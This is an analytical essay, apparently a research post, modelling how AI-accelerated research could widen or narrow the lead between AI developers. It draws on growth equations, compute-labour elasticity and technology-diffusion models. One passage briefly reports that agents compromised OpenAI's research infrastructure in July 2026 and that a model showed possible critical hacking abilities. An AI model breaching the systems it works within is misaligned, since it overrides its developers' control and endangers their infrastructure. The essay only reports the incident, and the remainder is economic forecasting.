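The philosopher Toby Ord argues that models like these make a vertical asymptote look too easy to reach. In the equations above, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can also fall between these two cases. For example, if capability, L, grows at a rate proportional to L × ln L, its percentage growth rate rises for ever, but capability never becomes infinite.

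In continuous equations this in-between class is narrow. Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once a growth model allows for the time that each round of improvement takes. A company has to design a new AI model, train it and put it to work before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time one round takes the generation time, written G here. If G is always at least a month, for example, a year can contain at most 12 rounds. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite, however large the improvements are.

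A vertical asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Rounds of 1 month, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two months, so an asymptote is possible. But if the rounds take 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, which rules out an asymptote even if capability rises enormously in each round. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero quickly enough. A company can redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

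Eth and Davidson suggest that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. A thirtyfold gain, for example, might make the next run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Davidson and Houlden's main result also held when they made training runs use up some of the gains. Ord's argument therefore does little to weaken a forecast of three years of progress in one year, which doesn't depend on an asymptote. It counts mainly against trajectories that keep accelerating for as long as the equations allow.

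The ratio of a leader's capability to a follower's can grow without limit even if capability never reaches infinity at a finite date, so whether growth has an asymptote matters less to a head start than one might expect. Ord gives the example of a system whose monthly growth rate is 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on. Its capability grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which has no vertical asymptote. If a follower is six months behind on the same path, the leader is about 6 times as capable when the follower starts to accelerate and about 220 times as capable six months later.

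However, a minimum generation time could limit the ratio. Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Growth is exponential at human speed at first, then accelerates as AI shortens the loop. When the loop cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, capability levels off. Suppose effective compute doubles every three months in the human phase and every month in the fast phase. A developer with a six-month lead then starts with 4 times as much effective compute as its rival. This ratio rises to 64 as the loop shortens, stays there through the fast phase, and falls towards 1 as both developers level off.

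*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, reaches a related conclusion with a model that includes a delay. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, N, similar to the one for an infectious disease. It is the extra research productivity that a small gain in capability feeds back into AI research, divided by how much harder that gain makes the next one to find. Gains that are lost along the way, for instance because nobody has time to check them, do not count. A small gain leads to larger ones in later rounds if N is above 1, and its effect fades if N is below 1.

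Burtsev's model measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so a small difference between two isolated developers is the logarithm of their ratio. This difference grows if N is above 1 and shrinks if N is below 1. More researchers or chips can speed up the growth, but the rate cannot exceed ln(N)/G, where G is now the delay before a gain in capability improves research. If N is 2 and the delay is six months, the difference can at most double every six months, however much effort the leader puts into research.

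Burtsev adds that a group of developers can be self-amplifying even when none of them would be alone, because improvements pass from one to another. Acceleration would then not necessarily favour the leader, since shared improvements speed everyone up.

### What the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss can show

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that might show such a loop. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. It reports the loss for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

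*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A feedback loop could produce this pattern if AI systems had begun to find better ways to pretrain their successors. But the loss curve does not show who or what found the improvements, or how much of the fall came from extra computing power.

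One alternative is that OpenAI was making up for lost time. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, ordinary human research could explain the sudden improvement. gw considers this the default explanation but does not claim that it is definitely true. If it is right, the loss should go back to falling more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog, whereas a strong feedback loop should keep it falling fast.

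Pretraining loss also does not reflect much of what makes models better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, mostly through later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). The slow fall in loss before 2026 therefore understates how fast the models were improving, and a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss does not mean that AI progress became seven times faster.

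The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI says that its test sample is small, and it changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, has since provided a curve for Anthropic's models, on which loss also falls over time. But companies use different test data and split text differently, so the two curves cannot show how far one company is ahead of the other.

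Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible reason from a METR research note published in December. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a better base model may not score proportionally higher when it can reason at length. Epoch AI had earlier tested which curves, including a hyperbola, best fit four measures of capability. A pair of straight lines, steeper for reasoning models than for the rest, best fit three of the measures, and a single straight line best fit the fourth. These results look more like one increase in pace than continuous acceleration.

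The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic has a similar alternative explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in late 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up about twofold only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If AI had caused Anthropic's acceleration, we might have expected OpenAI to speed up again. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. This would resemble the burst in the table above, where one developer pulls ahead until the other has its own burst and closes the gap.

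Davidson has more confidence in METR's finding, but in *Updates from METR report* (2026) he made a large update towards AI soon automating all of AI research and only a moderate one towards progress accelerating after that on a fixed stock of chips. Better models had added much more useful research labour than he expected, which had already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of chips. But the shortage could come later, and some recent progress may have come from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find for a while. Researchers can't tell from a doubled pace whether r is above 1, because a large increase in research labour speeds up progress at first even if r is below 1. They would need to know whether each new generation of models shortens the next doubling when computing power stays the same. OpenAI's loss has been falling faster only since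 February 2026, and gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for a major training run, so there has been time for perhaps three generations. OpenAI's computing power may also have grown in that time.

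## Compute and other bottlenecks that limit how far rivals diverge

In the growth models discussed so far, better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers. But those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If two developers have the same number of chips, the one with better AI may think of far more experiments than its rival but be able to run only a few more. A shortage of compute could then keep rivals close together, however much AI labour each has.

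### Labour and compute as complements

Two inputs are complements if more of one does little good without more of the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Let W be a developer's research labour, both human and automated, and let C be its computing power, with a fixed share going to experiments. The standard formula for the research input Q that they produce together each month is

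Q = [γ C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) W^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, economists use the Cobb-Douglas form instead, Q = C^γ × W^(1−γ).

If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as W grows. With unlimited labour, Q = γ^(σ/(σ−1)) × C. The ratio of the leader's research input to the follower's then equals the ratio of their compute, so if they have the same compute, they do research at the same pace.

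Suppose both developers have compute of 1, the weights are equal and σ is 0.5. The formula becomes Q = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/W). A leader with AI labour of 10 has a research input of 1.82, and a follower with AI labour of 5 has 1.67. Twice the labour gives the leader only 9% more research input. The table shows how this advantage changes with σ, and what happens if the leader has twice the compute instead.

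| Elasticity σ | Leader's extra research input from twice the labour (10 against 5, compute of 1 each) | Leader's extra research input from twice the compute (2 against 1, labour of 5 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 71% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 65% | 27% |
| Unlimited | 83% | 17% |

The cap applies to the research done each month, not to the level of software, because research accumulates. A shared bottleneck can make two developers' software more alike without bringing the follower any closer in time. Suppose the leader has 200 units of past research and the follower has 100, and they now add 12 and 11 units a month, a difference of 9%. After ten months they have 320 and 210, so the ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.5. After 100 months they have 1,400 and 1,200, a ratio of 1.17. But the time lead has grown from about 9 months to 17, because the leader passed 1,200 units 17 months before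 the follower did.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to determine whether σ is above or below 1 from how AI companies spend money. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace staff with computing will shift heavily towards computing. Under the formula above, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. σ can therefore be estimated as the slope of a line relating the log of the compute-to-labour ratio to the log of wages relative to the price of compute.

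The data are 27 observations, each covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek in one year between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook. Wages come from financial statements and from sources such as job postings and Glassdoor. The price of compute is the cost of renting the chips that each company probably used.

Whitfill and Wu fit two versions of the model. In the first, the inputs are labour and raw computing power, and they estimate σ at 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. The second replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This number is research compute divided by training compute, so it falls if models grow faster than the budget for experiments. In this version they estimate σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate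 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The estimates conflict because the price of computing fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing as it got cheaper, which suggests it was replacing labour. But models grew so fast that experiments near the frontier became more expensive, even relative to wages. If companies spent a growing share on these experiments despite the rising price, they probably couldn't replace them with labour.

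The biggest weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu divide outside estimates of each company's training compute by three, because The Information reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that every company could run the same number of frontier experiments in every year, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

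The same assumption undermines Whitfill and Wu's argument against the first estimate. They say that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute should not change σ, but it changes σ a lot. Because they calculate research compute as training compute divided by three, the control would absorb most of the variation whichever version was right.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and prices, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The second estimate stays close to zero or below it throughout, but the first is less stable. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. Since 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1, their data do not firmly establish that even raw compute and labour are substitutes.

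The data describe human researchers, who may learn less from small experiments than AI eventually will. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this does not affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. But if each generation of AI could learn from smaller tests than the last, compute would limit progress less and less.

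Whether a software intelligence explosion happens depends as much on σ as on r, the returns to software research. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion on fixed chips requires r above 1 if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must be above 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when the weights are equal. (Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a deduction for fixed computing power, so it isn't comparable to 2.) If σ is below 1, software would have to get so much easier to improve as it got better that a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

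### How tightly compute binds in 2026

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is some evidence about σ. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour would explain it. If compute grows no faster than before, software must be improving two to three times as fast. With σ = 1 and equal weights, research input is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four- to ninefold. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra thinks the required increase may be about tenfold by now, though this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

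A low elasticity would make such a speed-up hard to explain. For example, if labour and compute both start at 1 and have equal weights, a σ of 0.5 means that unlimited labour can at most double research input. A two- to threefold speed-up in software would reach or exceed that limit. If σ is 0.8, the limit is sixteenfold. So if AI labour did cause the doubling at Anthropic, σ is probably not as low as 0.5, but it could still be below 1, with a limit that research hasn't reached yet.

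According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. O’Shei (*Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, 2026) objects that testing an idea still takes cluster time, power and clean data, even if AI can cut the time it takes to write and debug an experiment from days to hours. This is a reason to expect the shortage of these inputs to get worse as research labour grows, but it is a weaker argument that the shortage has already stopped progress from speeding up.

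At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI notes that use of its coding agents rose over the same period, but that its computing power also grew a lot, so the record can't show how much labour achieves by itself. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Taken literally, and assuming σ = 1, these answers imply a weight on compute of about 0.6, close to the equal weights that Cotra assumes. But they also imply that the agents raise research input by only about 23%, far less than Cotra's figures for Anthropic.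 The mismatch may mean little, because the question was hypothetical and the companies differ, but it is a reason not to treat a tenfold gain in labour as established.

### Tasks that AI does badly

AI is much better at some research tasks than others. OpenAI's agents fail at most of the coding for systems that serve models, but from August to mid-October 2026 they succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems. Between March and October, their unaided success rate doubled on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that some of this increase may have come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, rather than from better agents.

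As agents take over the tasks they do well, people spend more of their time on the remaining tasks, which OpenAI expects to become the important bottlenecks. Suppose AI can do four fifths of the work and people must do the rest at their usual speed. If the leader's AI does its part 100 times as fast as people did, research as a whole goes 4.8 times as fast. If the follower's AI is only ten times as fast as people, its research still goes 3.6 times as fast. The leader's research is therefore only 35% faster than the follower's, even though its AI is ten times as fast.

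However, this kind of bottleneck can disappear suddenly. If the leader's AI learns to do the last fifth of the work as fast as the rest, the leader's research goes 100 times as fast as it did before automation, or 28 times as fast as the follower's. Two developers may therefore look evenly matched until one of them automates the last difficult task. Even then, the leader would need enough chips for its experiments, and each new model would still take months to train.

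Safety and security work can also slow research, probably the leader's first, because its models reach dangerous abilities first. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August, signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions, and the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by another 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so the restrictions delayed work on the most advanced model without leaving many chips idle.

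METR found an acceleration at Anthropic, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress.

The following month the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, because Google DeepMind may need AI's help just to keep up its old pace as improvements get harder to find, and more frequent releases do not have to mean faster progress. Kavukcuoglu's remark, made in an interview and without figures, is weak evidence that progress has sped up since October.

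### When a follower with more compute overtakes

The analysis so far assumes that developers have equal compute. When they don't, the same bottleneck can widen the gap between them. Once AI does nearly all the research, chips run both the experiments and the automated researchers, so doubling a developer's chips doubles both C and W, which doubles Q whatever the value of σ. A low elasticity therefore limits what a leader gains from better software, but not what it gains from more chips.

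This also means a follower with worse software can overtake if it has enough compute. Let A_L and A_F be the leader's and follower's software efficiency, and let m be the follower's compute divided by the leader's. The follower is already ahead in effective compute if m is greater than A_L/A_F. Otherwise, whether the follower can catch up depends on what limits research.

Suppose first that compute is the limit, so that research input is proportional to chips. The follower then does m times as much research as the leader every month and must overtake eventually if m is above 1. The time this takes is easiest to calculate when r = 1, because software efficiency is then proportional to accumulated research. If the leader starts with I_L units of research and adds q a month, and the follower starts with I_F and adds mq, the follower's effective compute is higher once m(I_F + mqt) > I_L + qt,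 which gives

t > (I_L − m × I_F) / (q(m² − 1))

In a simple example, the leader's software starts at 400 units and improves by 10 a month. The follower has twice the compute, and its software starts at 100 units and improves by 20 a month. The follower matches the leader's effective compute (compute multiplied by software quality) after 6.7 months, when its software is still half as good. Its software catches up after 30 months.

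Now suppose that labour can fully replace experiments. Research input is then proportional to the number of automated researchers, which depends on software as well as chips, so the leader's better software speeds up its research too. The growth rate of software is proportional to C × A^(1 − 1/r), and the follower's software grows faster than the leader's if

m > (A_L/A_F)^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, a follower with worse software needs a minimum amount of compute to improve as fast as the leader. A follower with more than this improves faster than the leader, and its speed advantage grows, while a follower with less falls further behind. If the leader's software is four times as good, the follower needs 1.26 times the leader's compute when r is 1.2, twice as much when r is 2, and 2.5 times as much when r is 3. If r is 1 or less, any advantage in compute eventually lets the follower catch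 up.

A follower only just above the tipping point may take so long to overtake the leader that software reaches its limits first. Both calculations also hold each side's chips constant, which favors the follower if the leader would otherwise use its higher income to buy more chips.

### Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

A leader with both better software and more compute wins on either assumption. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes this argument about the United States and China. More compute lets a company run more experiments, which produce better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research, better models help build their successors, so an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage". Anthropic says it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States and its allies tighten controls on chip exports and stop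 Chinese companies from distilling American models.

Anthropic cites forecasts that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Executives at leading Chinese developers say a shortage of compute is a main constraint, although they have an interest in saying so if they want to buy American chips.

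A simple calculation suggests that an elevenfold advantage in chips could produce a lead of about the length Anthropic describes. In this illustration, effective compute grows tenfold a year on both sides, with chips and software contributing equally. If China's software were always as good as America's, being 11 times behind in chips would put it 12.5 months behind. If China learned nothing from America and research input were proportional to compute, it would follow America's path about 25 months later, the time chips take to grow elevenfold.

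But the ratio of 11 is between countries rather than single projects. If the best-supplied American company had a fifth of American compute while China put all of its compute into one project, the ratio would be 2.2 and the company's lead would be four to eight months. Growth of a hundredfold a year would halve all of these leads.

A constant advantage in chips can produce a lead that eventually stops growing. In this example, the time lead levels off once the gap in software has widened to reflect the gap in compute. The lead would keep growing if America's share of chips kept rising, as the forecasts for Huawei suggest it might, or if AI research became self-accelerating.

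The strongest evidence against Anthropic's position is that Chinese developers have stayed so close to American ones with so few chips. Anthropic puts the American lead at only "at least several months" and attributes the narrow gap to distillation and loopholes in the export controls. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. China's developers clearly have more compute than Huawei's output would suggest.

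Still, the lead would also be short if compute mattered less than Anthropic thinks. For example, Google had the largest share of the world's advanced compute in the AI Futures Project's figures, yet it reported no speed-up in October. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict. If governments closed the loopholes, the American lead should grow towards a year or more within a few model generations. If it stayed at several months, that would suggest that Chinese developers can do without much of the compute that Anthropic considers essential.

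## Catch-up by diffusion, and what a follower gains from being behind

If Chinese developers get much of their progress from American research, they can stay within months of American companies with a fraction of the chips. Economists have studied this kind of catch-up between countries since the 1950s. They use models to explain how a follower can grow faster than a leader because it is behind, and why this advantage fades as the follower catches up.

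### The advantage of backwardness

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron first proposed the idea in a 1951 essay, according to Fishlow's *Review of Gerschenkron 1962* (2003). In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), Gerschenkron agreed that Germany in the late nineteenth century had broadly followed England's earlier path. But he argued that a latecomer may develop very differently from its predecessor, including at a different speed, because it started later.

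Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, argue that a country behind the frontier can adopt techniques that countries at the frontier had to invent. If it grew more slowly than the frontier for long enough, the widening gap would make foreign techniques easier to adopt, and its growth would pick up. If it grew faster, it would have fewer techniques left to adopt, and its growth would slow. In their model, every country therefore ends up growing at the same rate as the frontier, but some stay much further behind than others because of weak schools, poor management or barriers to new technology.

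Nelson and Phelps had already modelled catch-up mathematically in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). They wanted to explain why better-educated American farmers adopted new methods earlier, while less educated ones waited to see whether their neighbours succeeded. In their first model, the technology in use is always a fixed number of years behind the best known, and education shortens the delay. They found this unsatisfactory because people should adopt new techniques sooner when they have more to gain, so they proposed a second model in which users close a fixed share of the gap in each period.

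The same equation can describe two AI developers. Let L and F be the leader's and the follower's effective compute, and suppose that the follower makes progress only by copying. With a diffusion rate of δ, its effective compute grows by

dF/dt = δ(L − F)

Dividing by F gives the follower's growth rate, δ(R − 1), where R is the capability ratio L/F. If this is lower than the leader's growth rate, g, the ratio rises, which speeds the follower up. If it is higher, the ratio falls. The ratio settles where the two growth rates are equal, at

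R = 1 + g/δ

and the time lead is then ln R / g, as before.

### A shorter time lead with a larger ratio

Suppose δ is 0.1 a month and the leader doubles its effective compute every six months, so that g is about 0.116 a month. The ratio settles at about 2.2 and the time lead at 6.6 months. If the leader starts to double its effective compute every month instead, g is 0.693. The ratio then rises to about 7.9, which puts the leader much further ahead in capability, but the time lead falls to 3 months.

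Most of this change happens within three months after the leader accelerates, and the ratio reaches 6.4 by then. Unlike an isolated follower, a copier speeds up at once, because its pace depends on where the leader is now. The time lead settles below 1/δ, which is ten months in this example, however fast the leader grows.

If the leader stops, a follower that only copies closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and never quite draws level. If the leader's level is 2.2 times the follower's at that point, the follower needs about 17 months to reach 90% of the leader's level. If it is 7.9 times the follower's, the follower needs about 22 months. Catching up takes longer in the second case because faster progress, though it has more than halved the time lead, has left the follower with more to learn.

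### When the leader is too far ahead to copy

The Nelson-Phelps equation implies that a follower can always grow fast enough to keep up if it is far enough behind. This can't be true at every distance, because with δ at 0.1, a developer with 1% of the leader's effective compute would double its own about every two days.

*Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares this equation with a logistic one, in which copying adds δ(1 − 1/R) to the follower's growth rate. This term never exceeds δ, however far behind the follower is. One reason for such a limit is that advanced technology may not suit a follower with a different mix of resources. For example, an AI developer with few chips might gain little from a training method designed for a very large cluster.

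Their general formula includes both equations as special cases, along with one that lies between them, the Gompertz curve, in which copying adds δ ln R. The table applies all three to a follower that only copies, again with δ at 0.1 a month, as an illustration rather than an estimate.

| What copying adds to the follower's growth rate | Leader doubles every 12 months | Leader doubles every 6 months | Leader doubles every month |
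|---|---|---|---|
| δ(R − 1), Nelson-Phelps | Ratio 1.6, time lead 7.9 months | Ratio 2.2, time lead 6.6 months | Ratio 7.9, time lead 3 months |
| δ ln R, Gompertz | Ratio 1.8, time lead 10 months | Ratio 3.2, time lead 10 months | Ratio 1,024, time lead 10 months |
| δ(1 − 1/R), logistic | Ratio 2.4, time lead 14.9 months | Both grow without limit | Both grow without limit |

Faster progress shortens the time lead in the Nelson-Phelps case, leaves it unchanged in the Gompertz case and lengthens it in the logistic case. So when progress accelerates, diffusion shrinks the time lead only if copying gets much more productive as the follower falls further behind. In the logistic case, a follower that only copies can double every 6.9 months at best, so a leader that doubles every six months keeps pulling further ahead. The follower could still keep up by doing its own research if its growth from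 that research plus δ exceeded the leader's growth rate.

To find out which equation fits countries better, Benhabib and Spiegel used data on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, with average years of schooling as the measure of how well a country can absorb technology. Their main results favour the logistic equation, although some versions of the analysis are too imprecise to decide between the two. They estimate that a country needed an average of at least 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with productivity growth in the United States. Of the 27 countries below this threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years, while most countries above it gained ground. This is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be, because the threshold was estimated from the same data. By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, even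 though it had risen slightly.

A modern AI company is very different from a country whose adults average less than two years of schooling, so these results don't show which equation applies to AI. Evidence from a close race can't show it either, because the equations barely differ when the follower is close behind. When the ratio is 1.2, copying adds 0.20δ, 0.18δ or 0.17δ to the follower's growth rate, depending on the equation, but when the ratio is 8, it adds 7δ, 2.1δ or 0.9δ. Followers that have kept up well so far may or may not keep up with a leader that suddenly pulls away.

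### A follower that also does its own research

Real followers do research as well as copying. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan combines the two in one equation:

dF/dt = a + δΔ

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research and Δ is the capability gap. Copying stops if the follower takes the lead. In the full model, a grows with the follower's compute and capability, but treating it as constant is enough to show how the equation works.

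Suppose, for illustration, that the leader and the follower both gain 10 points a month on some scale of capability, and that the follower is 60 points behind, so the time lead is six months. If the follower gains 2 of its 10 points from its own research and 8 from copying, δ is 8/60, or about 0.133 a month.

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + δΔ a month. Solving for the time at which the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time,

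T = ln(1 + δΔ/a) / δ

which in this example is ln 5 / 0.133, or about 12 months. The leader stays ahead for twice as long as its time lead suggests. In the first six months the follower closes 41 of the 60 points, but it needs another six months for the last 19 because it has less and less left to copy. By the end it is gaining only the 2 points a month that come from its own research.

The term δΔ/a is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts, which is 4 in this example. If the follower had made all of its progress through its own research, at the same 10 points a month, it would have caught up in six months, the same as the time lead. A follower that depends more on copying takes longer to catch a leader that has stopped.

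### When a slower leader loses its lead

A leader might also slow down without stopping, perhaps to spend more time on safety. If it advances at speed v, the gap changes by v − a − δΔ a month and moves towards a resting gap of

Δ = (v − a) / δ

If the leader in the example slows from 10 points a month to 5, the gap shrinks from 60 points towards 22.5. The follower never overtakes, but its catch-up time falls from 12 months to about 7, so the leader has much less time to pause later without losing its lead. If the leader slows to 1 point a month, the resting gap is negative, and the follower overtakes after about 16 months. It can do so only if the leader becomes slower than the follower's own research, which adds 2 points a month, because copying can narrow the gap but can't take the follower past the leader.

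In Gan's full model, this dividing line is very low because the follower's own research is so weak. At full speed, the leader puts half of its compute into capability research, but it could cut this share to about 0.9% without ever losing its lead. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. In a scenario where the leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety, it stays ahead throughout, but the catch-up time falls as low as 4.5 months.

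Gan treats the follower's research programme as fixed in advance, which may be too favourable to a leader that slows down. In a simple version of Benhabib and Spiegel's model, a country should put all its skilled people on copying while it is far behind and all of them on inventing once it gets close enough. A follower that does little research of its own might therefore be capable of much more. If the follower in the example doubled its own research to 4 points a month as soon as the leader halted, it would catch up in about 8 months instead of 12. A government that judged a rival's strength by how much it copies today could badly overestimate how long a pause would be safe.

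### Where the numbers come from

Gan measures capability on an index that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader covers this distance in 18 months. Gan derives a diffusion rate of 0.106 a month from this figure, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. In the model, copying provides 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower's own research achieves only what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute.

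The inputs are judgements, not measurements, from the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposals for slowing American AI development, which put the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months. The group estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan took the middle of the range for the lead and calls the resulting numbers a scenario rather than estimates of what any country can do. Because the 81% is derived from the group's judgement that China relies on copying, it is not independent evidence of that reliance.

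The share is also sensitive to small changes in these judgements. In the version with constant speeds, if the catch-up time is 12 months, copying provides 94% of the follower's progress when the time lead is four months and 58% when it is eight. With a time lead of six months and a catch-up time of eight, the share is about 45%.

Gan also considers a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing. It would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months, rather than six, because computing power keeps growing and the follower has more compute for this stretch of research than the leader had. Between these extremes, a follower that gets 41% of its initial progress from copying needs 7.6 months. A follower six months behind can therefore take anywhere from about four months to a year to catch up.

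In Gan's main scenario, acceleration does little to change this. Progress speeds up so much that the leader covers the second half of the index in the last three of its 18 months. Yet if both sides race at full speed, the catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months. The choice of scale may be part of the reason. Research gets exponentially faster as Gan's index rises, so the index probably behaves more like the logarithm of effective compute than effective compute itself. Closing a fixed share of the gap on such a scale resembles the Gompertz case in the table more than the Nelson-Phelps case.

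### Would copying speed up too?

These calculations assume δ stays the same when research accelerates. In the Nelson-Phelps example, the leader's growth became six times faster. If δ also rose sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.6 a month, the ratio would stay at 2.2 and the time lead would fall to 1.1 months. If δ instead halved to 0.05, the ratio would rise to about 15 and the time lead would be 3.9 months. To keep its original time lead of 6.6 months, the leader would have to reduce δ to 0.007, which means preventing 93% of the copying.

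There is good reason to expect δ to rise as AI improves. Nelson and Phelps made it depend on education because educated people are better at judging which new techniques are worth adopting. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses a similar equation for countries that import AI instead of building it. It multiplies the diffusion rate by a term that can change over time and represents openness to trade or the ability to absorb technology. An AI developer's ability to absorb a rival's methods would depend partly on its own AI. Capable agents could read a rival's research, work out what it left unsaid and test a version of the method much faster than human staff.

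But parts of the process would still take time. Kokotajlo's argument that leaks, spies and sales move at human speed applies here, and even a follower that learned a method immediately would need to train a new model with it, which takes about three months by Forethought's estimate. Nelson and Phelps suggested combining their fixed delay with their gap-closing equation. In the earlier example, if the follower can't use anything it copies until three months later, the time lead is 9.6 months when the leader doubles every six months and 6 months when it doubles every month. In the faster case, the delay raises the ratio from 7.9 to 63. Even if copying were otherwise instant, the time lead could not fall below three months unless training runs became shorter.

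δ will most likely rise, but by less than the pace of research does. In the Nelson-Phelps case, the ratio would then grow while the time lead shrank, as in the central example. In the logistic case, the follower could still fall behind permanently. If the leader doubled every month, δ would have to rise about sevenfold before a follower that only copies could keep up.

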